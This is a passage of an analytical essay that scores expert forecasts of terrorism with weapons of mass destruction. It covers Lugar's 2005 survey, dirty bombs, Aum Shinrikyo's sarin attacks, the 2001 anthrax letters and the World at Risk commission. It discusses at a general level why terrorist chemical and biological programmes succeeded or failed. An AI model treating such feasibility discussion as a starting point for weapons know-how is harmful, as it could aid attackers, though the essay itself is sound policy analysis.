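The four average probabilities allow a rough check on calibration. They add up to 1.3, the number of these events the group expected within ten years, and none occurred as worded. Ghouta should not be counted, although it would bring the total to one and close to the expected number, because the experts were estimating the chance of a terrorist attack, which Ghouta was not.

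### The headline of 70 percent

Lugar wrote that the combined risk of an attack with any of the four weapons was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. The 70% figure is the best-known number from the survey, although it was not an answer to any survey question. CBS News' *Experts Warn Of Future WMD Attack* reported it as a "70 percent risk", omitting "as much as".

If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the chance of avoiding all of them. With the ten-year medians, this is

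$$1 - (0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.60) = 0.67$$

The five-year medians give 48 percent. The averages give 61 percent over five years and 80 percent over ten. Booker and colleagues say that no combination of averages or medians yields 50 and 70 percent. They are right about the exact figures, but the medians come within three points of both, so Lugar's staff may have combined the medians and rounded up.

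Lugar warned that simply multiplying the probabilities was invalid because the risks were not independent. A terrorist organisation able to carry out one such attack is probably more able to carry out another, and good police work reduces all four risks. This makes the combined chance lower than the formula gives. Using the medians, it could be as low as 40 percent, if the other attacks happened only if a dirty bomb also went off. Lugar's "as much as" was therefore reasonable, and the press was wrong to drop it. The 70 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 if it covers terrorist attacks and nuclear attacks by anyone, and 0.09 if it covers any attack with these weapons, because Ghouta then counts.

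### How much a quiet decade proves

A 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack in ten years means a 71 percent chance of no attack, and a 5 percent chance means a 95 percent chance of none. The decade without an attack therefore favours the lower forecast by 95 to 71, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the lower one a 57 percent chance of being right. The evidence would favour the lower forecast by ten to one after about eight decades without an attack.

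Booker and colleagues got a similarly modest result by a different method, treating the spread of the experts' answers as a starting range of belief and updating it on the absence of an attack. The ten-year nuclear estimate fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent. They offered this as an illustration because they doubted the quality of the answers. Elsewhere they call the experts poor predictors, based partly on calculations that extend the five-year estimates to later periods that Lugar had not asked about. The absence of attacks is evidence too weak to support that verdict, at least for the nuclear question.

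The higher the probability a forecast gives, the easier it is to discredit if the event doesn't happen. Allison twice gave better-than-even odds, and if those forecasts were right and independent, the chance that both would miss was at most one in four. Their failure favors a rival who had said 5 percent each time by nearly four to one. William Perry, another former defense secretary, said in 2004 that there was a 50 percent chance of nuclear terrorism by 2010. That forecast missed too, but it isn't a third independent failure because it covered some of the same years as Allison's first.

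Lugar's four questions are likewise stronger evidence together than separately. If the risks were independent, the average forecasts implied a 20 percent chance that none of the attacks would happen, while forecasts of 5 percent on each question would have implied an 81 percent chance. Since none happened, the result favours the lower forecasts by about four to one, or by less if the risks overlap.

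The experts' clearest error was in predicting how many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Their average answer was four within ten years, and only eight of 77 respondents expected fewer than two. At most one country got them, North Korea, which announced early in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one in 2006. Over twenty years, 60 of 63 respondents expected at least two additions, but by mid-2025 there was still no second. The experts may have judged terrorists better, but their excessive pessimism about governments, the easier question, is a reason to discount their other estimates.

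### Alarm and expertise

In *Pondering the Chances Of a Nuclear Attack* (The Wall Street Journal, 2005), Carl Bialik argued that arms experts tend to overstate risks because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and brings them prominence and funding. Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon intelligence official who took part in the survey, told him, "If you survey the boys who cry wolf, they cry wolf." Cordesman had skipped many of the percentage questions because he considered them imprecise and loaded.

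This bias can arise even if experts are not self-interested. Michael Krepon, another respondent, looked back at the survey in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) and endorsed the political scientist Richard Betts's explanation that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". Lugar's choice of respondents may have added to the bias. None thought their country was spending too much on preventing the spread of these weapons, and more than a quarter named his own programme, or one of its aims, as the top priority.

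Dan Diller, who oversaw the survey, replied that his team had not set out to elicit exaggerated risks, and that some respondents had given low probabilities or zero. This answers the charge of rigging, but the group could still have leaned towards alarm despite a few low answers. The experts also had little method to guard against such bias. Bialik emailed about two-thirds of them, and none of the handful who replied had used any computation. James Dobbins of RAND called his answers "guesstimates".

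Richard Falkenrath of the Brookings Institution, who had also taken part, offered a better defence. He thought such a survey could help governments rank dangers, even though experts had "no leg to stand on when you're predicting an absolute number". If everyone exaggerates every risk to the same degree, the order can still be right. But this survey supported, at most, ranking dirty bombs first. Booker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the nuclear, biological and chemical averages over ten years. Their tests gave conflicting results on whether the radiological average differed from the others, though the analysis that made most use of the individual answers put it above the nuclear one.

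Most people who cited the survey used the absolute numbers anyway. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and mid-2023. Only 14 criticised its methods or results, and another 15 raised doubts but still used the figures. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, 14 mentioned how much the answers varied.

Some who cited the survey also misreported its results. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce two examples in the appendix to their review: a nursing thesis that moved the possible nuclear attack from anywhere in the world to American soil, and a blog post that turned the probabilities into a 30 to 40 percent *increase* in the likelihood of attack. A witness told a House of Representatives hearing that the experts' consensus was a 50 percent chance within ten years, which matches none of Lugar's averages, and added that he thought the experts were too optimistic.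 Still, Baxter, Booker and Scouras found little evidence that the survey had changed policy or anyone's mind.

### Dirty bombs

Lugar's experts ranked a dirty bomb attack first among the dangers, and confident warnings about one predated the survey. In 2002 the US attorney general said a dirty bomb could cause "mass death and injury". Zimmerman recalls that experts had told a Senate hearing in March that year that such a bomb could do economic harm but was unlikely to kill or injure anyone beyond the reach of the explosion. By 2004 the forecast of an attack was appearing in headlines such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dirty Bomb Called 'All but Inevitable'*, although specialists still disagreed over whether an attack would kill thousands of people or nobody.

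Joseph Cirincione, one of Lugar's respondents, later said it was "just a matter of time" before Islamic State or another terrorist group got radioactive material. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, quoted him and objected that nobody had ever detonated a dirty bomb. Predictions such as "all but inevitable" and "a matter of time" can't be scored because they have no deadline. Lugar's question had one, and its 40 percent forecast had the worst Brier score of the four forecasts as worded.

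Warnings have continued in 2026. Walla (2026), in *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond*, pointed to two radiological incidents in Europe on a single day. They came more than a decade after Lugar's deadline, and an incident can be far smaller than the contamination of much of a city. In November, CNN reported US intelligence that Iran might be planning a dirty-bomb attack in Washington. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran potentially planning 'dirty bomb' attack in DC, US intelligence suggests*, CNN's sources said the planning was meant to give Iran more options and did not show that an attack was imminent. The report concerned a government rather than a lone actor, and Prager (2026), in *More questions arise about Israeli role in Iran dirty bomb story*, called it disputed.

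The lack of radiological attacks is more surprising than the lack of nuclear attacks, because the material is much easier to find. The Washington Institute, a policy research organisation, notes that radioactive sources are widespread in medicine, agriculture and industry, and that governments report scores of thefts and losses a year. According to one assessment that Baxter and colleagues reproduce, a dirty bomb is feasible for small groups with little money or technical knowledge. According to another, a well-organised group would face no insurmountable obstacle, but the task would still be very difficult.

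A reluctance to kill doesn't explain the absence of dirty bomb attacks either, because a weapon that frightens many people and kills few should suit the terrorists Brian Jenkins described in the 1970s, who wanted an audience more than casualties. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reports that specialists have wondered for years why no attack has happened. It also mentions disrupted plots, so prevention is probably part of the answer. Another part may be that terrorists who want spectacle can get it more reliably with ordinary explosives, and that those who want mass deaths have little use for a dirty bomb. Lugar's experts gave their highest estimate to the dirty bomb, whose material is the most accessible, and may have paid too little attention to whether the people who could build one would choose to.

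## Aum Shinrikyo and the chemical attacks expected to follow it

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people. Lugar's experts already had this example when they estimated the chance of a major chemical attack. Many forecasters concluded that other groups would soon do the same, while others concluded that if such a rich organisation could do no more than this, smaller groups and individuals would do even less.

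### Expectations before Tokyo

Ron Purver, an analyst at Canada's security service, had almost finished a survey of the published literature when Aum Shinrikyo attacked. He added a postscript about the attack but left the main text of *Chemical and Biological Terrorism* (Purver, 1995) unaltered, so it is a written record of earlier expectations, which people tend to misremember after a famous event. Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism* reprints the chapter that compares the experts' views.

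Most of them thought that terrorists could make chemical or biological weapons if they wanted to. Neil Livingstone came closest to a prediction about lone actors, writing in 1982 that "any reasonably competent graduate-level chemist or biologist" could make weapons at home that would terrorise a city. His claim was about ability and had no date, so it cannot be scored. Others doubted that one person could manage every stage of the work.

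Observers disagreed more about whether anyone would want to carry out such an attack. According to Hoffman (2000), in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*, the usual view was that mass killing would not serve terrorists' purposes, as Brian Jenkins had argued about nuclear weapons. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1977 that one could take it for granted that most existing groups would abstain.

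A few sceptics doubted terrorists' ability as well. In 1976 Mengel argued that the skills and materials existed, but that a group would struggle to find technicians willing to help kill thousands of people. Mengel thought an individual might accept indiscriminate slaughter, but a group with that aim would probably fall apart. In 1978 Mullen called the danger "vanishingly remote". As late as 1992, Griffiths called the chance of terrorists using these weapons "remote at this time".

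Elliott Hurwitz wrote in 1982 that the odds of an eventual mass-casualty attack were "perhaps even or slightly higher". Robert Kupperman, who had not expected such terrorism in 1979, was calling it a significant risk by 1993. In November 1994 a newsletter reported that experts thought terrorists "almost certain" to begin using weapons of mass destruction within five years.

The Tokyo attack came four months after that report, so the five-year forecast came true only for groups. One attack does not disprove the claim that the chance was remote, but it is strong evidence against Mullen's use of "vanishingly".

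Experts who had warned of a terrorist chemical attack were right that one would happen but mostly wrong about who would carry it out. Their lists of likely attackers included the Japanese Red Army, Hizbollah and the Abu Nidal Organization. Reader (2012) reports in *Globally Aum* that nobody in the US administration had heard of Aum before the attack. In the autumn of 1994, General James Clapper, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said of terrorism with such weapons, "It is amazing we have not seen any actual incidents." Aum had already killed people with sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto that June.

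### What Aum had, and what it did

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Hoffman puts the worldwide membership above 50,000 and the sect's assets at hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a billion. Aum recruited science and engineering graduates from leading Japanese universities and gave them laboratories and generous budgets. As many as 80 scientific staff worked on chemical weapons, and probably no more than 20 people worked on biological ones.

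Aum also had years in which it could fail without being stopped. In 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, explains that the Japanese authorities generally left religious organisations alone because the state had persecuted them before 1945. They left Aum alone despite complaints from parents and neighbours and signs that the sect was involved in murder. In 1993 the police took samples after people living near an Aum building complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

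Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on candidates for parliament and won almost no votes, and Asahara then decided to hasten the catastrophe. That year members tried to spread a biological toxin near two US naval bases, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace, among other places. Hoffman counts at least nine biological attempts in all. They appear to have harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice the attacks of 1990. A much less ambitious sect had done more damage in 1984, when followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

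In March 1994 Aum tried to assassinate the leader of a rival religion with sarin, but the attempt failed and contaminated the attackers. On June 27 the sect used sarin to attack a neighbourhood in Matsumoto, where three judges were expected to rule against it in a land dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 660 were injured, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, a medical study of victims of the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks. Older accounts give seven deaths.

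By the following March the sect feared a police raid, and Japan's Ministry of Justice states that Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent it. The ministry counts 13 deaths, and another victim died years later. The number of injured depends on the definition. The Tokyo police received 6,226 injury reports, and the government has paid benefits to more than 5,800 injured people. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 others who sought medical help. Hoffman cites research that found 73.9 percent of those treated had shock, emotional upset or psychosomatic symptoms. If that share applies to about 5,000 patients, the sarin physically affected some 1,300 of them, roughly in line with Byers's figures for severe and moderate cases.

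The choice of injury figure for the Tokyo subway attack greatly affects statistics about this kind of terrorism. Binder's data set records at least 5,845 injuries from all CBRN events in 35 years, barely more than the Japanese government's figure for Tokyo alone, so it must use a much lower number for that attack. If a mass-casualty attack is one that kills or injures 100 or more people, both Tokyo and Matsumoto qualify on any of these counts. Hoffman denies that Tokyo caused "mass casualties", but he evidently has a higher threshold in mind.

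The attack did not save the sect. Up to a third of Japan's police joined the hunt for those responsible, and courts sentenced Asahara and some of his followers to death. Japan executed them in 2018.

### Why the chemists got further than the biologists

Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because it had caused the casualties, and apparently nobody had questioned the sect's leaders in detail about the biological one. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former leaders, including some on death row, in detail about the biological programme for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the second edition of the resulting study.

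Danzig's main explanation was training. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that, at the launch of the first edition, he said working with bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can rely much more on written knowledge. Seiichi Endo, the sect's leading biologist, had specialised in viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria, which his relevant degrees and ample money did not make up for. Bleek, who took part in the early stages of the research, likewise thinks the case shows that tacit knowledge matters more in biology than in chemistry.

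The chemical programme also had about four times as many people as the biological one. The difference may be partly a result of the chemical programme's progress, since the sect came to treat chemical weapons as a substitute for its failed biological ones.

Aum's other weaknesses affected both programmes. Zanders notes that it chose staff for their devotion, did not tell them about each other's work and left relatively unskilled members to run its installations. The people who developed the weapons also planned and carried out the attacks, though they had no experience of such operations. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, who could start or revive a programme on a whim. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span that rarely took technical problems seriously.

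Fear of the police also disrupted the sect's weapons programme. In 1990 officers who knew nothing about the weapons arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig called paranoia an important disruptive factor in such programmes, and it can evidently disrupt them even when the police are not looking for weapons.

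These faults explain why Aum did badly in general, but both programmes shared them, so they do not explain why its chemists did better than its biologists. They probably did more damage to the biological work, though, because it required more skill and Aum promoted the devout over the skilled.

After the biological failures, Asahara decided that Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government planned such a deception, but agrees that biological terrorism is harder than people often claim. He also warns that Aum's incompetence contributed about as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more capable.

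### The predicted imitators

Experts had predicted imitation before the Tokyo attack. Purver's survey found wide agreement that a first mass-destruction attack, however unlikely, would make a second more likely. After Tokyo, officials applied this reasoning with great confidence. In July 1995 Philip Wilcox, the US State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, told a conference that a barrier had fallen and that such attacks would probably happen again and again. That August, ICT's article *Non-Conventional Terrorism* (1995) reported that many scholars thought it "only a matter of time" before similar groups followed. At Senate hearings that autumn, Senators William Roth and Sam Nunn both spoke of a new era.

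Tucker and Jenkins made smaller claims, neither of which implied that attacks would become common. Tucker wrote in the 1996 article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* that the attack had weakened a psychological taboo. Jenkins thought it had broken a taboo, and said that other groups would now ask themselves whether to do the same: "It is now more likely that at least some will say yes."

The forecasts also had open critics. The political scientist David Rapoport argued in 1999 that the world had not crossed a threshold and that the money going into defences against these weapons was largely wasted. Zanders thought the forecasters' method was faulty. Because they knew little about what any particular terrorist group wanted or could do, they studied how vulnerable their own cities were and treated each weakness as a threat, so anything conceivable came to seem likely. He accepted that terrorists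 could acquire chemical or biological weapons, but thought that enormous obstacles made this less likely and that any weapons they did acquire would probably be of much lower quality than those in military arsenals.

Reader found that the dissenters had little influence. Between 1998 and 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars on protection against chemical and biological attack and held hundreds of public exercises, which suggests that the obsession with these weapons went beyond the rhetoric Stover described. Some former officials thought this obsession had left the country less prepared for the hijackings of September 2001, but Reader considers it an overstatement to say that Aum directly contributed to the success of those attacks.

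*The Threat of Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (Purver, 1995) mentions a wave of apparently imitative attacks in Japan, especially around Yokohama, within months of the Tokyo attack. Some caused hundreds of casualties. Purver does not identify the attackers, so a lone actor may have been among them. The attacks had not spread abroad by August 1995. Five years after the Tokyo attack, Hoffman observed that terrorists still relied on the gun and the bomb, as they had for more than a century, and that none of the expected changes in their weapons had occurred.

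According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a "mass casualty event" with CBRN weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist group carried out a CBRN attack on the scale of the Tokyo attack in that time, so the forecast failed if they meant an event at least that large. If 100 injuries count as mass casualties, the Yokohama incidents may have fulfilled it almost immediately, though hardly in the way the forecasters intended.

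### Chemical attacks by insurgents

Chemical attacks became more frequent later, but most came from insurgents, not from apocalyptic sects. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of US strategy, lists the organisations that used chemical agents most often between 1990 and 2020. Islamic State comes first with 31 uses, followed by the East Turkistan Liberation Organization with 21, the Taliban with 17, Aum (the only sect among the five) with 16 and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge with 15.

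Islamic State carried out its chemical attacks while it governed large parts of Iraq and Syria. It had cities, factories, tax revenue and an army, and it had replaced the local police, so it did not have to hide its work from them. Even so, it and other insurgents mostly used simpler methods than Aum had, often relying on common industrial chemicals. The National Academies cite research showing that such attacks have been far less lethal than attacks with nerve agents.

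Chemical attacks could still injure many people. In March 2016 Iraqi officials reported that Islamic State attacks in and around the town of Taza had killed a three-year-old girl and injured about 600 people. But such attacks have generally killed few people. Binder's figures imply an average of fewer than two known deaths across all CBRN attacks and attempts, including Aum's.

Wilcox's forecast that chemical attacks would recur therefore held only for groups. His reasoning held up less well. If the Tokyo attack had broken down a barrier, other terrorists should have followed soon afterwards and in similar ways, but Islamic State's attacks came about twenty years later, during a war. Islamic State also had a nearer example than Aum in the Syrian civil war, where chemical attacks were already occurring and more than 90 percent of them involved industrial chemicals.

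### Whether individuals would do worse

Hoffman found Aum's record reassuring. He wrote that the group's failure to do more harm, despite all its advantages, "speaks volumes" about the difficulties facing any less well-endowed group. An individual with a tiny fraction of Aum's money and staff should be able to do even less harm.

Soon after the attack, Stern wrote in the commentary *Weapons of Mass Impact* that Aum had come close to killing large numbers of people. Purver thought that smaller but equally dedicated groups could cause mass casualties, and that other terrorists might learn from Aum's mistakes. Danzig compared the danger from such sects to Russian roulette, because most have bizarre and sterile ideas, "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded".

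Hoffman's argument assumes that Aum's wealth made it capable. The interviews suggest that Aum wasted much of that wealth, so a smaller, poorer group with better judgement might have done as well or better.

No terrorist group or individual is publicly known to have killed as many people with a nerve agent as Aum Shinrikyo did in Tokyo more than thirty years ago. If other terrorists had been learning from Aum, some of them should have improved on its results by now. Aum's own progress was also modest, from eight deaths at Matsumoto to 13 in a crowded subway nine months later.

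Terrorists have had an easier way to kill than chemical weapons, so the lack of successors to Aum doesn't prove that chemical attacks are too hard. In *Toxic Terror*, Tucker judged that the Tokyo attack had probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. A month after Tokyo, Timothy McVeigh and a few associates, who had no sect, fortune or staff of scientists, blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City. They killed 168 people, about thirteen times as many as Aum had in Tokyo. Anyone comparing the two attacks had little reason to copy Aum unless they specifically wanted to use poison.

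Aum was a large organisation, so it is at best indirect evidence about lone actors. The attacks may have required fewer people than its size suggests. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally committed most of the serious crimes, and many of the others who helped probably did not know what they were working on. But even a dozen people is more than a small cell, and these could use the sect's money, buildings and labour.

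A person working alone would avoid some of Aum's troubles, with no leader to flatter and no colleagues to keep secrets from. But the sect survived repeated failures because it could pay for another attempt, assign new people to it and shelter behind its status as a religion. Few individuals could fail for five years, injure themselves in the process and carry on unnoticed. In this respect Hoffman's conclusion seems right for individuals, even though his argument from wealth is weak.

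Aum also disproved half of what Mengel had written in 1976, because the group held together while planning indiscriminate murder. Its members believed in Asahara, and their earlier crimes made it hard to leave. Mengel's other claim, that a single person might accept the consequences of such an attack more easily than a group, may still be true. If so, the people most willing to carry out such an attack are often those with the least help.

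Individuals have used chemicals as weapons, but rarely for ideological reasons. According to the National Academies, 42 known perpetrators used a chemical agent for ideological reasons, of whom 28 were formal organisations and fewer than ten were individuals. Lone actors make up about 55 percent of perpetrators when the count includes people with no ideology, who typically act out of a grudge, for money or under a delusion.

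One of these private crimes was deadlier than the Tokyo attack. In 2002 a shopkeeper in Nanjing, China, poisoned a business rival's food, killing about 40 people and making some 300 ill. So a lone actor has carried out a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, but he used a ready-made poison rather than the kind of weapon that Livingstone thought a graduate chemist could make at home.

Aum's biological failures are weaker evidence about individuals than its chemical record is, because the sect's biologists lacked a skill that some people acquire in their jobs. Despite its money, Aum did not gain the experience that an insider with years of laboratory practice would already have had.

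## The 2001 anthrax letters and the forecasts they prompted

Six years after the Tokyo attack, someone with that kind of experience apparently carried out a biological attack. In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went to several American news organisations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases: 11 of the inhaled disease, five of them fatal, and 11 of the milder skin form. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. He had worked for 27 years as a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

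The 2001 anthrax letters are probably the closest known match to the prediction that an individual would kill with a biological weapon. They fell well short of a mass-casualty attack, and the sender may not have intended one. The notes in the first letters advised the reader to take penicillin, although the later ones said "You die now".

The letters caused disruption out of proportion to the number of victims. *World at Risk* (2008), a report to the US president and Congress by the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, cites an estimate that they cost the economy more than $6 billion. It also says that officials were slow to recognise the disease. When two assistants to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw developed skin anthrax, health experts wrongly attributed it to a spider bite three times, and the correct diagnosis came nearly three weeks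 after the women were exposed.

### The case against Ivins

The FBI spent 600,000 investigator hours on the letters and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. For a while it suspected another scientist, whom it later cleared. It named Ivins in August 2008, days after he had died of an overdose, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010.

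A year later a National Research Council committee, which the FBI had asked to review its science, found the scientific evidence weaker than the department had said. The spores in the letters shared several genetic features with spores in a flask at Fort Detrick. That was consistent with the FBI's belief that they came from the flask, but the committee thought investigators had not properly explored other explanations. It concluded that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The committee also wanted further study of samples from an overseas site that had given inconsistent signs of the same strain, according to the National Academies' press release on the review, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011).

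The committee offered no opinion on whether Ivins was guilty. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The Justice Department replied that investigators rarely solve a case through science alone, and that it had relied on the whole investigation, much of which the committee had not reviewed.

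These doubts do not greatly change what the case implies about lone actors. If another employee of a laboratory that held the strain sent the letters, the sender was still an insider, and quite possibly working alone. The case would be irrelevant only if an organisation was responsible, as some experts believed at first. Tara O'Toole, a prominent biosecurity specialist, blamed al-Qaeda in a memorandum that circulated among senior officials. But al-Qaeda never managed to obtain a virulent strain of anthrax, according to *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2019), a chapter that the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg wrote about ten years before it was published.

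### An attacker with twenty years' practice

If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the attacks alone, without a sect, a fortune or a team of biologists, so Aum's failures do not prove that a biological attack takes an organisation. But he had worked with anthrax for 20 years, and his job gave him lawful access to the bacteria and to an excellent laboratory. Joy and Rees had warned about people whom new technology would make dangerous, whereas Ivins's abilities came from a long career in a government laboratory. The case is no evidence that anyone outside such a laboratory had acquired them.

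It is less certain that only a specialist could have carried out the attack. The committee said it could not draw significant conclusions about the sender's skills from the scientific evidence. Leitenberg was more confident, and thought the quality of the material pointed to a professional. He had warned in an earlier monograph, *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), that nobody could use the letters to judge what terrorist organisations might do until the sender was identified. After the FBI named Ivins, Leitenberg called the attack an outlier. The commission, considering the same facts, wrote that the country should be less concerned about terrorists becoming biologists than about the chance that "biologists will become terrorists".

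Leitenberg estimates that before 2001 perhaps several hundred American scientists worked with the agents of most concern to biodefence. By August 2008, after a surge of spending prompted largely by the letters, the government had authorised 14,797 scientists to work with them. An official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified in 2009 that this growth in the number of scientists would "inevitably" increase the risk of an attack by a laboratory scientist.

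In Bostrom's calculation, the number of people able to attack had gone up at least tenfold. Yet no similar attack has come to light in the 25 years since the letters. Either very few of these scientists are willing to attack, or the vetting and record-keeping that Congress required from 2002 have stopped those who are. The record-keeping was poor for years. In 2009 the Fort Detrick laboratory found 9,202 vials that were not recorded in its database, which listed about 66,000. The lack of further attacks is therefore probably due more to how few scientists are willing to attack than to the rules.

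### Food poisoning and ricin

The Rajneeshees' food poisonings of 1984 made 751 people ill, which is far more victims than the anthrax letters had and enough to count as a mass-casualty attack. The sect was only testing its plan, and it failed to win the election. By 1984, a prediction that someone would cause mass casualties with a biological agent would therefore have *held for groups only*, if it did not require deaths.

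Individuals have mostly turned to toxins, poisons that living things produce. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, found records of only 11 biological incidents since 2012, all small. They describe simple toxins such as ricin as the most common biological weapons. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, which limits how many people they can harm.

In April 2013 someone mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and two other officials, but nobody was injured. Reuters' *Ricin letters case* (2013) reported that prosecutors charged a Mississippi man and then dropped the charges. His lawyer believed that someone had framed him, and a man he had been feuding with later pleaded guilty.

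Similar cases still occur. In October 2026, federal prosecutors announced the indictment of a 34-year-old Ohio man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He had already been convicted over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). The new charge is for possession, not an attack, and no court has yet ruled on it. In a small insider case the same month, a former laboratory worker at the University of Wisconsin–Madison received a six-month sentence for trying to poison a colleague with chemicals over a workplace grievance (The Patriot KEIB AM 1150, 2026, *UW Lab Worker Sentenced For Attempted Poisoning*).

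According to Leitenberg, the reports that offshoots of al-Qaeda made ricin in Britain, France and Iraq were spurious. The genuine toxin plots are evidence that some individuals want to use poison, but they have usually had a particular victim in mind and have harmed few people.

### The forecast for 2013

In 2007, Congress set up the commission behind *World at Risk*, under the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. Its nine members, including Graham Allison, had 180 days to finish. They and their staff interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, and the report came out in December 2008.

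The commission opened its report by forecasting that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It thought the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear, because a biological weapon would present fewer technical hurdles. It accepted that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, but believed that a group could quickly gain the ability by recruiting skilled scientists.

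Hundreds of news reports led with the forecast. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission had not tried to explain how it reached the figure, beyond saying that it had talked to many experts. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, also criticized the forecast, saying it depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Few readers of the commission's report would probably have guessed this, because it also described an imaginary anthrax attack with more than 13,000 deaths.

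The verdict depends on how much harm the forecast required:

| What counts as an attack with a biological or nuclear weapon | Did terrorists do it by the end of 2013? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One that kills or injures at least 100 people | No | *Failed by its deadline* |
| One that kills at least one person | No known case | *Failed by its deadline* |
| Any use of a biological agent or toxin, even if nobody is hurt | Yes, if the 2013 ricin letters were terrorism | *Held* |

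The most lenient reading has some support. The commission's definition of biological weapons includes ricin, and Sokolski's phrase "might kill" could cover a poisoned letter that harmed nobody. When critics objected to the forecast, Graham pointed out that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars.

But the commission did not apply this reading to the past. It wrote that no bioterrorist attack had occurred since 2001, although ricin had turned up in the Senate majority leader's mailroom in 2004 without hurting anyone. If that incident did not count before the forecast, similar letters should not count after it. Allison also described the forecast more narrowly when he defended it before a House committee in January 2009, asking how likely a "successful" nuclear or biological attack was (Belfer Center, *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*,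 2009). Even on the lenient reading, it is doubtful that a man who mailed poison to get a rival into trouble was a terrorist. The fairest verdict is therefore that the forecast failed by its deadline.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" adds to the confusion because US criminal law applies it to ordinary bombs. In the same month as the ricin letters, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. The commission clearly did not mean ordinary bombs, since it had confined its study to biological and nuclear weapons.

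It could also point to the word "unless" in its forecast, as Allison could with his book. But in January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast with the same condition and deadline, so it evidently thought governments had not yet done enough. Preventive action could therefore explain the failed forecast only if it came in the four years that remained.

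If "more likely than not" meant 51 percent, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.26 as a miss and would have scored 0.24 as a success, so the dispute over the ricin letters barely changes its score. It matters much more for William Frist, the Senate majority leader whose mailroom had received the ricin. In January 2005 Frist told the World Economic Forum that "an inevitable bio-terror attack" would come within ten years. "Inevitable" implies a probability of 100 percent, so Frist gets the best possible score, 0, if the ricin letters count and the worst, 1, if they do not.

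### Leitenberg's objection

Leitenberg was the most persistent critic of these forecasts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) praised his 2005 monograph and quoted its charge that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk for a decade. Politicians had also begun to object. On the day the commission reported, Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was "time to retire the fear card".

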